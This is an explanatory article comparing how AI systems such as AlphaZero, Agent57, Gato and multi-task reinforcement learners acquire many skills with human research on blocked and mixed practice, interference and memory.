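# Learning many skills at once: what AI algorithms can do, and how they compare with people

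## The claim that no algorithm learns many skills at once

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long aimed to build one machine that can learn many different skills. People do this routinely. A four-year-old, for example, learns to talk, draw, climb and get along with other children over the same months. Machines have matched or beaten people at many individual skills, but researchers and journalists have often said that no existing algorithm learns many skills at once as people do. Here, a skill is anything a learner can do well or badly by a stated measure, such as playing one video game or translating one language. Experimenters usually call it a task.

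The claim matters for judging how far machines are from the breadth of human ability. It also matters for comparing how much experience people and machines need, since a person's experience contributes to many skills, while a chess program's contributes only to chess. Two prominent statements of the claim, from 2016 and 2020, each combine several assertions that can be true or false separately.

### Weights, training and use

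Nearly every system in this dispute is a neural network, a mathematical function loosely modelled on nerve cells. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a screen, into an output, such as a joystick move, by multiplying and adding many numbers. Some of these numbers come from the input. The others, called weights, are part of the network and store what it has learned. They start out random, so an untrained network plays at random. The learning algorithm uses experience to improve the weights. People write that algorithm and feed training data into the network, as Scientific American explains, but they don't set the weights by hand.

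The usual training procedure is gradient descent. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network and measures the error with a formula called the loss. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this step many thousands or millions of times. Reinforcement learning is a way to train a program when nobody can supply the right answers in advance. The program acts and receives a reward or a penalty, and the adjustments make the rewarded actions more likely.

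AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, combines the two. The network of Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each possible move, p, together with a forecast of the result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The program plays against itself, and before each move it searches through likely continuations, which yields a better set of move preferences, π, than the network produces alone. Gradient descent then reduces the loss

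l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of the game, θ stands for the weights and c is a constant. The first term penalises wrong forecasts. The second penalises move probabilities that stray from the search's preferences, and the third keeps the weights small. Nothing in the formula is particular to chess, so the same algorithm will serve for another game.

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Its developer usually trains it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Before release the developer normally freezes the weights, so conversations with users don't change them, whereas people keep learning as they use what they have learned. The model can still use anything in its current input, which in some products includes notes stored from earlier conversations.

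### Two statements of the claim

In October 2016 the technology site The Verge published an article on the limits of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Techyes' *These are three of the biggest problems facing today’s AI* reproduces the text. In it, Raia Hadsell, a research scientist at DeepMind, makes an unusually strong form of the claim. She said that "there is no neural network in the world, and no method right now" that could learn to identify images, play the arcade game Space Invaders and listen to music. She was making two claims, one about the networks that existed in 2016 and one about ways of training them.

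Hadsell's evidence came from games. The year before, DeepMind had announced a system for 49 games of the old Atari console, but its engineers had to retrain it for each one. Training on all the games together went badly because, she said, the rules interfered with one another. When the network was trained on the games in turn, it forgot the earlier ones. "We can't even learn multiple games," she said. Her own group had a partial remedy, the progressive neural network, which links a new network to older ones so that it can use what they have learned. It learned altered versions of Pong, with the colours inverted or the controls flipped, much faster than a network starting from nothing. But the chain of networks grows with every task, and she expected it to end up "too large to be tractable".

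In March 2020, *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first program of its kind to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games of a widely used Atari test set. The second statement comes from MIT Technology Review's report on this result. The magazine wrote that Agent57 could learn 57 games but not all at once, because it had to retrain for each new one, and that people often missed this. It said AlphaZero had the same limitation with its three board games, and concluded that true versatility, "which comes so easily to a human infant", was still far beyond AI.

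This common view persisted into September 2021, when Fortune (2021) described the AI boom as one of software that performs a single task well. It treated a single program with many abilities as something only artificial general intelligence (AGI) would provide, meaning the hoped-for machine with roughly the full range of human competence. Eight months later DeepMind announced Gato, a single model that, according to Undark's *The long uncertain road to artificial general intelligence* (2022), could perform over 600 tasks, including driving a robot, captioning images and identifying objects.

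### One algorithm or one trained system

MIT Technology Review's reservation depends on the difference between a general algorithm and a general trained system. An algorithm can be called general if engineers can run it again from scratch on a new skill and get a good result, while a trained system is general if one set of weights has all the skills.

AlphaZero is a general algorithm, but each trained copy plays only one game. Silver and colleagues used the same network design and settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the amount of random noise that makes the program try unusual moves, which they scaled to the number of legal moves in each game. They trained a separate copy for each game, from random weights, for 700,000 steps. The chess copy overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours. The shogi copy passed the champion program Elmo in less than two hours, and the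 Go copy took eight hours to pass the version of AlphaGo used for comparison. None of the copies learned anything about the other two games. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind repurposed its AlphaGo AI to beat the best chess* correctly reported at the time that there were three separate copies, and that the chess copy alone played 44 million games against itself. DeepMind's later account, *AlphaZero*, describes "a single system" that taught itself all three games, which is fair to the algorithm but misleading about the weights, because each game had its own set.

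The same habit appears in arguments about intelligence in general. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, contrasts Deep Blue, the chess machine that could not even play checkers, with the algorithms behind AlphaGo, which later excelled at chess and Atari games too. This is a sound comparison of algorithms, since AlphaGo's methods carried over to other games and Deep Blue's did not, but it is not evidence that any one trained machine could play all those games.

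Generality of the algorithmic kind was itself hard to reach, as the Agent57 work makes plain. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues scored a program on each game by

(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

so that 0% means no better than arbitrary joystick moves and 100% means as good as the human reference player. Averages of this figure can mislead, because some games have hardly any ceiling. MuZero, another DeepMind program, averaged 5,662% against Agent57's 4,766%, helped by games such as Beam Rider, where it reached 27,469%. Yet it missed the human mark on six of the 57 games and played one of them, Venture, no better than chance. In Skiing, where the human reference player was very good, a perfect run would earn only about 108%. The researchers therefore also capped every game at 100% before averaging, which stops a triumph in one game from hiding a failure in another.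 On that measure MuZero had 90% and Agent57 had 100%.

Different games also need different settings. Skiing gives its reward only at the end of a run, so a program has to give great weight to distant rewards. R2D2, an older program, beat the human benchmark on Skiing when researchers set that weight very high, but with the same setting on every game it became unstable and did worse overall. Agent57 addresses this with a selection rule, the meta-controller, which tries 32 styles of play, from highly exploratory to purely score-seeking, and favours those that score highest in the current game.

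Those styles share a network, so a small version of the many-skills problem arises inside each single game. The researchers isolated it in a toy world, an empty room of 15 by 15 squares with one coin in it. Taking the coin earns a point and ends the round, so the score-seeking style should walk straight to the coin, while the exploratory style should avoid it and visit all the other squares. When one network had to estimate the value of both styles, the score-seeking style got worse as the researchers raised the reward for exploring. This is called interference, where learning one task makes performance on another worse. Using separate networks for the value of points and the value of novelty largely fixed the problem. Without that split, Agent57's result on ten difficult games fell by more than 20%.

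MIT Technology Review returned to the subject in October 2020, calling the move from "one-algorithm" to "one-brain" AI one of the field's biggest open challenges and a necessary first step for those who want AGI. It added that even a one-brain machine would be only a better general-purpose tool, not yet a true intelligence. Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial general intelligence* (2020) reproduces the passage.

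When people say that a person has many skills in one brain, they usually mean that the skills draw on common resources, so a fair test of a machine should require one set of weights, with most of them in use for most of the tasks. Without that requirement, an engineer could store 57 trained copies of Agent57 in one program, add a switch that recognises which game is on the screen, and have a machine that plays 57 games very well. But nothing it had learned in one game would help it in another, which is called transfer and is the opposite of interference, and its size would grow in step with the number of games. Progressive networks do allow some transfer, but Hadsell worried about the same growth in their size.

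### Three meanings of "at once"

Nobody in this dispute uses "at once" to mean within the same second, as when someone talks while driving. That sense would also be a weak basis for claiming that people are superior, since a company can run many copies of one language model and answer thousands of people in the same second.

"At once" can also mean within one training run. Gradient descent works on batches, and a batch may hold examples of several tasks, so one adjustment of the weights has to work for all of them. Researchers call this joint training, or multi-task learning. AlphaZero's batches held 4,096 positions each, all from the same game. MIT Technology Review meant joint training when it wrote that Agent57 could not learn 57 games at once, and so did Hadsell when she spoke of rules interfering.

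"At once" can also mean within one period of life. Someone who takes up the piano and Spanish in the same year practises them at different times, but has some of both by the end of the year. An infant learns many things at once in this sense, which has no exact counterpart in the training of networks. Joint training has a similar outcome, because both skills are there at the end. Training on one task after another follows a similar procedure, provided that the earlier skill survives. The contrast between Agent57 and the human infant compares a machine's single training run with several years of a child's life, so even if both halves of the contrast are true, they don't show whether the machine lacks something that the child has.

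### Four readings

These distinctions divide the claim that no algorithm learns many skills at once into four separate claims, and a different example would refute each one.

| Reading | What it asserts | An example that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| First | No single network holds many skills | One set of weights that captions photographs, steers a robot and holds a conversation |
| Second | No network learns many skills in one run as well as separate networks would | One network, trained on 57 games together, that scores as high on each as 57 networks trained singly on the same data |
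| Third | No network adds skills later without losing old ones | A chess network that learns Go a year later, from games of Go alone, and plays chess as well as before |
| Fourth | No network does so from about as much experience as a person has | A program that reaches a person's level at several unfamiliar games after as many hours of play as the person had |

A machine can pass one of these tests and fail the rest. For example, a network that has a thousand skills may have needed a thousand lifetimes of data to learn them, and one that learns new skills without forgetting old ones may learn very slowly.

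On the first reading, as a description of existing networks, Hadsell's sentence is now false, whatever its merits in 2016. A language model uses one set of weights to translate between dozens of languages, write computer programs, explain a point of tax law and compose verse, and many current models also take in pictures and sound. Gato was already a counterexample in 2022.

The second reading can be tested by measurement. The result depends on the size of the network and on how well the tasks go together, since joint training can produce transfer as well as interference. It also depends on how much data and computing time the separate networks get. The joint network faces a much harder test if each separate network can use as much as the joint network uses for all the tasks than if the separate networks must divide that amount among them.

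The current dispute is over the third and fourth readings: whether a network can keep adding skills after its main training, and how much experience it needs. Definitions of AGI have shifted accordingly, and the number of skills a system has no longer settles whether it qualifies. Fortune's definition required only that one piece of software handle multiple tasks, while IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* requires the capacity to acquire new skills efficiently and to carry knowledge into new settings "without task-specific retraining". Some experts took the Gato model's 600 skills as a sign that AGI was near, but Undark's report on Gato described AGI as a machine that would not need giant troves of data to learn a task.

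In later learning, the obvious difference between people and released models is that the models' weights are frozen. If a user spends an afternoon teaching a language model the house rules of an unusual card game, the model may play it well by evening, but its weights have not changed, and the lesson is lost in a new conversation unless someone supplies it again. Making the skill last in the network itself requires more training, which can damage old abilities, in bad cases abruptly, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, linked this gap to how much experience learning takes. People have episodic memory, a store of particular events that they can draw on after a single occurrence, and Legg regarded it as one of the things that let them learn from so little. He said that language models had nothing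 of that kind, and that developers were trying to make up for it by lengthening the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, which he thought was closer to human working memory.

When the claim first became popular, AI systems needed far more experience than people did to learn. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning then at the University of Sheffield and part of Amazon's AI team, told The Verge in 2016 that deep learning systems needed hundreds of thousands of times more information than people to understand a concept or recognise a feature. Agent57 also needed a lot of experience. It took up to 5 billion frames of play per game to pass the human mark on 51 of the games, and 78 billion to pass it on Skiing. At the console's 60 frames a second, 5 billion frames is more than two and a half years of unbroken play, and 78 billion is about 41 years. A person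 new to Skiing already has years of practice at seeing and moving, which Agent57 lacked, so comparing playing time alone overstates the difference in learning ability by an unknown amount.

Later work greatly reduced the amount of play needed for some games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares the scores of a later program, MEME, with those of Agent57. At Asteroids, MEME scored 217,587 after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, while Agent57 scored 105,058 after 90 billion. At Alien, MEME scored only 41,049 after 200 million frames and 83,683 after a billion, compared with Agent57's 252,890 after 90 billion. MEME also learned each game separately, as Agent57 had, so the improvement came entirely from a better algorithm for learning one game at a time, not from applying what it learned in one game to another.

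## How people learn several skills over the same period

Writers who say that machines don't learn many skills at once as people do are assuming that people do it well, and they rarely say which human ability they mean. People can do two things at the same moment, such as walking and talking. They can also practise several skills in the same weeks, keep old skills while adding new ones, and use old skills to learn new ones faster. Experiments support a more modest view of people's capacity for continual learning than the common one. *Semantic Anchors Facilitate Task Encoding in Continual Learning* expresses the common view when it calls this capacity exceptional and points out that without it a surgeon would forget one procedure after learning another.

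The dispute is about learning several skills over the same period, not doing two things at once. People are not especially good at that either. Drivers, for example, react more slowly when they talk on the phone.

### When a new skill damages an old one

The clearest examples of people failing to keep an old skill come from experiments on arm movements. In a task developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described by MIT News, a volunteer holds a handle on the end of a robot arm and steers it to a target on a screen. The target then vanishes and another appears 10 centimetres away. The arm can push on the hand in a fixed pattern, called a force field. At first the push bends the volunteer's path, but with practice the volunteer counters it in advance and moves almost straight again. If a second field then pushes the opposite way, the same muscles have to make the opposite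 correction.

Brashers-Krug, Shadmehr and Todorov found that people who learned two fields on the same day retained significantly less of the first field the next day than a control group did. They called this catastrophic interference, another name for catastrophic forgetting. They left open whether learning the second field had erased the memory of the first or only made it harder to retrieve.

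Studies disagree on whether a gap between the two lessons prevents interference. In 1996 Brashers-Krug, Shadmehr and Bizzi reported no disruption when four hours separated the lessons, which suggested that a motor memory becomes stable within hours. But in 2004 three laboratories jointly reported full interference between opposing fields even after a day or a week. Mattar and Ostry (2007) gradually changed a series of movement tasks over a month and found that a person's performance at any point reflected a weighted average of earlier learning. The weights shifted with time, so motor skills can apparently still change long after people learn them.

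Opposing force fields, which push a person's hand in opposite directions during a reach, are designed to be hard to learn together. *The Value of the Follow-Through Derives from Motor Learning* reports that people learn neither field when the two simply alternate. People could learn both when each reach led straight into a second, undisturbed movement that was different for each field. People can therefore keep conflicting skills apart, but they need something in the situation or in their own plans to separate them.

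### Mixed and blocked practice

Most people who learn several skills in the same weeks are not learning opposite skills. They mainly have to decide whether to finish one skill before starting the next or to mix them. Psychologists call the first approach blocked practice and the second interleaved or random practice.

In a 1919 experiment by Pyle, described in Lee and Simon's *Contextual interference* (2004), people sorted 150 numbered cards into 30 compartments, using two different layouts of the compartments. One group practised in blocks, spending 15 days on each layout, while the other switched every day. The blocked group was faster throughout, except at the changeover, and Pyle concluded that people should form one set of habits and then the other. But Pyle measured only speed during practice, not what people remembered afterwards.

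In *Contextual interference effects on the acquisition, retention, and transfer* (1979), Shea and Morgan compared blocked and mixed practice. When a coloured light came on, participants had to pick up a tennis ball, knock over three of six small barriers and put the ball back, as fast as possible. The task had three versions, with different barriers to hit. Everyone attempted each version 18 times, either in three blocks or in a mixed order. The blocked group improved faster during practice, but the mixed group did better when tested ten minutes and ten days later. The mixed group also did better on new versions of the task, especially the most complex one.

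Lee and Simon give several explanations, which may all be partly right. Mixing may make people compare the tasks and so remember them more distinctly. It may also make them drop the plan for one movement and rebuild it a minute later, as they will have to do in a delayed test. Or, in blocked practice, the later blocks may damage what people learned in the earlier ones, as in the force-field experiments. A small neural network in a 1992 simulation showed this last effect, doing better after blocked training on the patterns it had practised most recently.

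Two analyses of pooled studies estimate how large the advantage of mixing is. *High contextual interference improves retention in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) pooled 54 studies with 2,068 participants. *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and Solarská, 2024) pooled 34 studies with 1,421 participants to examine performance on tasks that people had not practised. Both express the advantage as the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals' scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

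| Studies | Advantage of mixing when tested at least a day later | Advantage of mixing on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| In laboratories | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| In sports and other applied settings | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.34 (not significant) |
| Participants under 18 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Participants aged 60 or over | 1.45 | 1.28 |

These averages are uncertain. Removing ten outlying results lowers the overall figure for retention from 0.63 to 0.43, and removing three outliers lowers the applied figure to about zero. The reviewers assessed the methods of 59 retention articles and rated only three better than weak. The result for young people is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.90 to 0.94, so mixing might help children a good deal or harm them.

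*Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025) describes classroom research in which students who mixed their practice scored higher than those who practised in blocks, both one day and 30 days later. Overall, the evidence gives little reason to think that practising several compatible skills in the same period harms lasting learning. It often makes practice slower and more error-prone, which people may mistake for a sign that they are learning less.

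### Two languages from birth

Children who grow up with two languages are probably the best natural example of learning two large skills at once. They pass the main milestones, such as first words, at roughly the usual ages, and they don't have to give up one language to acquire the other. But each language tends to develop more slowly than it would alone. In 2012 the psychologist Erika Hoff and colleagues compared 47 toddlers learning Spanish and English with 56 learning only English. The bilingual children were behind in English vocabulary and grammar, but their total vocabulary across both languages was about the same size as the other group's.

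The simplest explanation is that two languages have to share a child's limited hours of conversation each day. This resembles a joint training run in which two tasks share a fixed amount of data. Learning a second language mainly leaves less time for the first, and catastrophic interference plays little part. Equal total vocabulary also doesn't mean equal knowledge of the world, because a child who knows both "dog" and "perro" gets credit for two words for the same animal.

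### The same two tasks for people and networks

Few experiments have given people and neural networks the same skills to learn in the same order. *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018) did so with pictures of trees, which had five levels of leafiness and five of branchiness. On every trial, a participant saw one of two gardens, then a tree, and decided whether to plant it. In one garden, leafiness determined whether a tree grew well or badly, and in the other, only branchiness mattered. Participants had to work this out from the points they won or lost.

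The first experiment divided about 200 adults into four groups. Each person did 200 training trials in each of two gardens. One group finished all the trials in one garden before starting the other, a second switched gardens every 20 trials, a third switched every two trials, and the fourth had the gardens in random order. Everyone then took a 200-trial test with unfamiliar trees, the gardens in random order and no feedback.

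The group with the longest blocks did best, outperforming the random-order group by 0.47 standard deviations and the group that switched every two trials by 0.80. It did better even on test trials where the garden had just changed, although its members had experienced only one change during training, compared with many for the random-order group.

Flesch and colleagues examined people's mistakes to find the reason. A learner who understands the task divides the trees by leafiness in one garden and by branchiness in the other. People trained in random order more often leaned towards a single rule for both gardens that blended the two features. The blended rule gives the right answer when the two correct rules agree but fails when they conflict. Training in long blocks helped people form two separate rules.

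However, the four groups scored about equally when each rule depended on a combination of leaves and branches, and was therefore hard to put into words. The blocked learners still had more accurate rules, but they made more random errors, which cancelled the gain. In a further experiment, participants first arranged the trees on a screen by similarity. Those who already tended to treat leaves and branches as separate features gained the most from blocked training, if the rules followed those features.

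The researchers then trained image-recognition networks on the same two tasks, with 10,000 trials per task. The networks soon mastered both tasks when the trials came in random order. When trained on one task at a time, they mastered the first but fell to chance on it after training on the second. Prior knowledge of the trees reduced this forgetting. The researchers trained another network to compress the tree pictures into two numbers and reconstruct them, without any gardens or points, and gave its compressed descriptions to a new network as input for the planting task. The new network retained some of its ability on the first task after learning the second.

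The order that worked best for people worked very badly for a standard network, but the comparison overstates people's advantage in some respects. Adults have seen trees all their lives, whereas the network started from random weights and needed 50 times as many trials. The researchers also recruited 768 people across their experiments but analysed only 583, leaving out those who scored 55% or less in the test, where guessing would give about 50%. The excluded people may have been inattentive or found the task too hard, but either way the published averages describe only people who had learned something. The experiment also didn't test whether people still knew both rules a month later.

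People also learned better in blocks when the material was stories rather than trees. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, participants read 200 short stories and repeatedly predicted what would happen next. The opening location, such as the Jungle Brew House or the Deep Ocean Cafe, determined which of two patterns the story followed, but nobody told the participants this.

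These findings seem to contradict those on barriers and tennis balls, where mixing worked better. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) offers a way to reconcile them. It proposes that people learn in two ways. They can work out a rule from recent examples and hold it in mind, which is easier when examples of the same rule come together. They can also build up associations slowly through many small changes, but then a long block of one task weakens what they know of another. Blocks should therefore help when there is a simple rule to find, and mixing should help otherwise. This account fits much of the evidence, including the finding that blocks did not raise scores on the rules that were hard to put into words.

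Engineers may be able to imitate people's advantage in learning from blocked training, where each task is practised for a long stretch before the next. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* shows that a standard network can reproduce people's better performance after such training if it is changed in two ways. The first change makes the signal for the current task fade slowly, so that it blurs when tasks switch rapidly and stays clear in long blocks. The second strengthens links between the task signal and the units active with it, which helps give each task its own part of the network.

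### A rule and a set of memories

*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) found a closer match between people and machines. It tested 530 people and small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Participants saw a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, with another picture in the middle, and had to choose the digit that belonged to the middle picture. They could succeed either by memorising which digit went with which picture or by discovering that the right digit was always three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. Tests with new pictures measured knowledge of the rule, and tests with familiar pictures in an unhelpful ring measured memory.

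What people learned depended heavily on how often pictures recurred. When all pictures were equally common, people scored 86% on the rule test and 7% on the memory test, where guessing gives 10%. When a few pictures dominated, they scored 17% on the rule test and 97% on the memory test. Transformers showed the same trade-off. Hardly any people or transformers learned both abilities until the researchers made the training half varied and half repetitive. Then 17 of 50 people (34%) and 62% of the transformers learned both.

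In this small case of learning two things at once, the machines succeeded more often than the people. The order of the examples again affected the two differently. The transformers lost whichever ability they had learned first. People memorised the pairs equally well whether they saw the varied or the repetitive examples first, but they also showed some interference, because those who began with the repetitive examples had more trouble finding the rule later. The other orders the researchers tried, including two that alternated the kinds of example, made no significant difference.

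### Fast and slow memory

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems, an influential explanation of how people keep old knowledge while adding new. A system that stores all its knowledge in shared connections can find what many experiences have in common. But if it changes those connections quickly, each new lesson overwrites older ones, and if it changes them slowly, it can't remember something that happened only once. According to the theory, the brain avoids this problem by having two systems.

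When a French speaker starts learning Spanish, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores each day's lesson as a set of particular events, in patterns of activity that overlap little with those for other events. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds general knowledge such as French, and any one experience changes it only slightly. Later, during sleep or quiet rest, the hippocampus reactivates the stored events, and each replay trains the cortex a little more. These replays are mixed with other memories and new experiences, so the cortex in effect trains on a mixture instead of on Spanish alone. This lets it adjust to Spanish without losing French, and after enough repetition it can produce what it has learned without the hippocampus. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) compares the cortex in this theory to a network's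 weights, and the hippocampus to the recent text in a language model's input.

Some of the evidence comes from people with brain damage. After surgeons removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain in 1953, he could form almost no new lasting memories of events, but he kept his language and much of what he had learned long before. Experiments on rats support the idea of replay. Cells in the hippocampus that fire together while a rat explores tend to fire together again when it sleeps, and rats learn a maze more slowly if experimenters disrupt the bursts of brain activity in which this replay happens.

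The theory explains memory for facts and events better than it explains skills. Molaison learned to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved over several days without remembering that he had ever tried it. Evidently people can learn some movement skills with little help from the hippocampus. Replay also cannot explain why Flesch and colleagues found an advantage for blocked practice. If it worked only by turning blocked experience into mixed experience, people who had actually mixed their practice should have done at least as well. Using separate patterns of brain activity for each task may be a further safeguard. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) reports that in brain scans of people who had learned the tree tasks in blocks, the patterns for the two tasks were largely independent.

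### The limits of transfer

People also use old skills to learn new ones, which is often what gives an adult the advantage over an untrained network. But a skill usually helps only with similar ones. In 1980 psychologists described a student who had practised remembering strings of digits for more than 230 hours and raised his limit from seven to 79, partly by treating groups of digits as running times. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could remember only about six.

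Many schools and companies have hoped that training one skill would improve unrelated ones, for example that chess lessons would make children better at mathematics. In 2017, the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed meta-analyses of chess, music and working-memory training. Trained people often showed modest gains in unrelated abilities when they were compared with people who had done nothing special. The gains were close to zero when the comparison group had done another engaging activity, so expectations and general stimulation probably account for much of the apparent benefit. Training does improve the practised skill and often closely related ones.

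Transfer can also lead to interference. In recent experiments at the University of Oxford, people learned one rule-based task, then another, and then returned to the first. The more similar the tasks were, the more the first helped with the second, and the more the second then interfered with the first. Some participants reused what they knew and later did worse on the first task, while others kept the tasks separate and benefited less from their similarity. Neural networks showed the same pattern.

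To learn several skills as people do, a machine would therefore have to become competent at them over the same period, though perhaps more slowly at each, and keep most of what it knew through long stretches spent on something else. It would still be learning as people do if it got worse at skills that required opposite responses and had no cue to tell them apart. Its old skills would have to help it learn closely related new ones faster, but if learning chess made it no better at mathematics, it would be doing about as well as a person.

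## Training one network on many tasks together

The second reading of the claim is that a network trained on many skills together does worse than separate networks that each learn one. Researchers have tested this most directly on agents, which are programs that act in a game or simulated world and learn by trial and error. Joint training of agents used to fail so often that the claim was a fair summary. In more recent experiments, joint training has matched separate training on several sets of tasks and beaten it on some, most clearly when all the tasks involve the same simulated body.

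Joint training is hard for agents, partly because their own behaviour determines the data they learn from. A network that learns to label photographs has a fixed set of examples, but when an agent gets worse at a task, it also collects worse data about that task. Many agents also learn from their own predictions. After each action, the agent updates its estimate of future reward using the reward it just received and a new estimate of the rewards that will follow, so one bad estimate can make others worse.

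### Copying experts

For years engineers got around the difficulty by training a separate expert network on each task, then training one new network to imitate all the experts, a method called distillation. The new network has all the skills, so it is a counterexample to the first reading. But each expert still had to learn its task separately. As Yu, Kumar and colleagues pointed out in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), this means the method doesn't reduce the amount of experience needed, which joint training was supposed to do.

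Gato, DeepMind's model with 600 skills, also learned by imitation. In *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) report that it learned control tasks by copying more than 63 million demonstrations from simulated environments. They call this impressive but object that such demonstrations are often unavailable, and that the skill of whoever produced them limits how well the model can perform.

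In an earlier paper, *TD-MPC2* (2023), the same three researchers trained one agent with 317 million weights on 80 simulated robot tasks. It used reinforcement learning, so it could in principle improve on the behaviour in its data, but those data were still 545 million steps recorded from other agents. None of these systems shows whether one network can practise many tasks by itself and learn them as well as separate networks would.

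### How tasks interfere

In joint training, each task has its own loss, and a change to the weights that lowers one loss may raise another. Yu and colleagues call two tasks' gradients conflicting when the angle between them is greater than 90 degrees, meaning its cosine is negative.

Two tasks can conflict even in a network with only two weights. Suppose the first task would improve fastest if one weight rose by three small units and the other by one, a change written as (3, 1). The second task would improve fastest with a change of (−2, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the dot product, 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5. Dividing this by the product of the two changes' lengths, √10 and √5, gives a cosine of −0.71, or an angle of 135 degrees. The tasks conflict because the cosine is negative.

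Ordinary joint training adds the two changes, (3, 1) and (−2, 1), and gets (1, 2). If the step is very small, each task's gain is proportional to the dot product of this step with that task's best change. The dot product is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 for the first task and 1 × (−2) + 2 × 1 = 0 for the second, so the step does not improve the second task.

Such conflict is not always harmful. The summed gradient still gives the direction that lowers the combined loss fastest, and later steps may help the neglected task. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict does serious harm when one task's gradient is also much larger than the other's and the loss curves sharply, so that its slope at the current weights poorly predicts the effect of a full step. The step then helps the dominant task less than the slope suggests and hurts the other task more.

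Unequal gradients often come from unequal rewards. A point in Pong is worth 1, while other Atari games give hundreds of points for one success. If the first task's rewards in the example were ten times as large, its best change might be (30, 10), and the sum would be (28, 11). The second task's gain would then be 28 × (−2) + 11 × 1 = −45, so each step would make the network worse at the second task. The first task would dominate because of the scale its designers used for scoring, even though nobody decided that it mattered more.

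Interference also depends on the size of the network. With two weights, almost any change affects both tasks. A network with many millions of weights can change in far more ways, many of which help one task while hardly affecting another. A small network may therefore have to make compromises that a large one can avoid. Language models trained on several tasks show interference too, as *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) describes.

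### Gradient surgery

Yu and colleagues' remedy, called PCGrad, alters the gradients before the computer adds them. If the gradients of tasks i and j conflict, PCGrad removes from each one the part that points against the other:

gᵢ ← gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ

Here gᵢ and gⱼ are the two gradients, and ‖gⱼ‖² is the squared length of gⱼ. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are, so training on one task can still improve another. With more than two tasks, PCGrad compares each task's gradient with all the others in random order.

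In the example, the first task's change becomes (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2), and the second's becomes (−2, 1) + 0.5 × (3, 1) = (−0.5, 1.5). Each is now at right angles to the other task's original change, so to a first approximation it does the other task no harm. Their sum is (0.5, 3.5), which gives the first task a gain of 5, as before, and the second a gain of 2.5. The second task would still gain 2.5 if the first task's rewards were ten times as large. However, the new step is longer than the plain sum, and if both had the same length, the first task would gain less from the new step. PCGrad therefore divides the loss from the conflict between the tasks but doesn't remove the conflict.

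Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door or pressing a button. A single network trained with PCGrad learned all ten tasks in a small set and about 70% of those in a set of 50, while one trained without it learned fewer than half of the tasks in either set. Separate networks eventually did as well as PCGrad but needed about 2 million more steps of practice on the small set and 15 million more on the large one. On these tasks, the second reading was already false in 2020, provided that engineers corrected the gradients.

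The reason for this success is less certain. When Yu and colleagues followed training on two of the tasks, the harmful combination of conditions was common at first and became rarer once the network began to solve the harder task. Their explanation predicts this, but the conflict may also have faded because the network was learning the task for some other reason. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that PCGrad has no clear quantity to minimise at each step, which makes it hard to prove where training will end up. It also argues that PCGrad works well only if the order of the comparisons is random, which suggests that removing the conflicting part is not always right. The paper's own method, CAGrad, looks for a step that helps the worst-served task as much as possible while staying close to the average gradient.

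Later tests on Meta-World confirm that the training method makes a large difference. In *T3S* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a plain shared network succeeded in 25% of attempts across 50 jobs with varying goals, and a network with a separate output layer for each job succeeded in 29%. CAGrad reached 67%. The paper's own method reached 65%, and each update took less than a twentieth as long as CAGrad's. This method lets each job use its own selection of the network's shared features and gives more practice to jobs where progress is slow. Every method had the same jobs and the same total amount of practice, so most of the plain network's failures were not due to any basic incompatibility between the jobs.

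### Larger networks

Gradient surgery may be unnecessary if the network is big enough. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) presented BRC, a method that combines three design choices, including a larger value network. The value network is the part of an agent that predicts how much reward will eventually follow from an action.

The most important is size. Simply enlarging a value network had often made agents worse, because training became unstable. BRC's network adds the output of each block of layers to the block's input, so information can pass through unchanged, and it rescales the numbers inside each layer to keep them in a steady range. These changes let Nauman and colleagues enlarge the network to about a billion weights.

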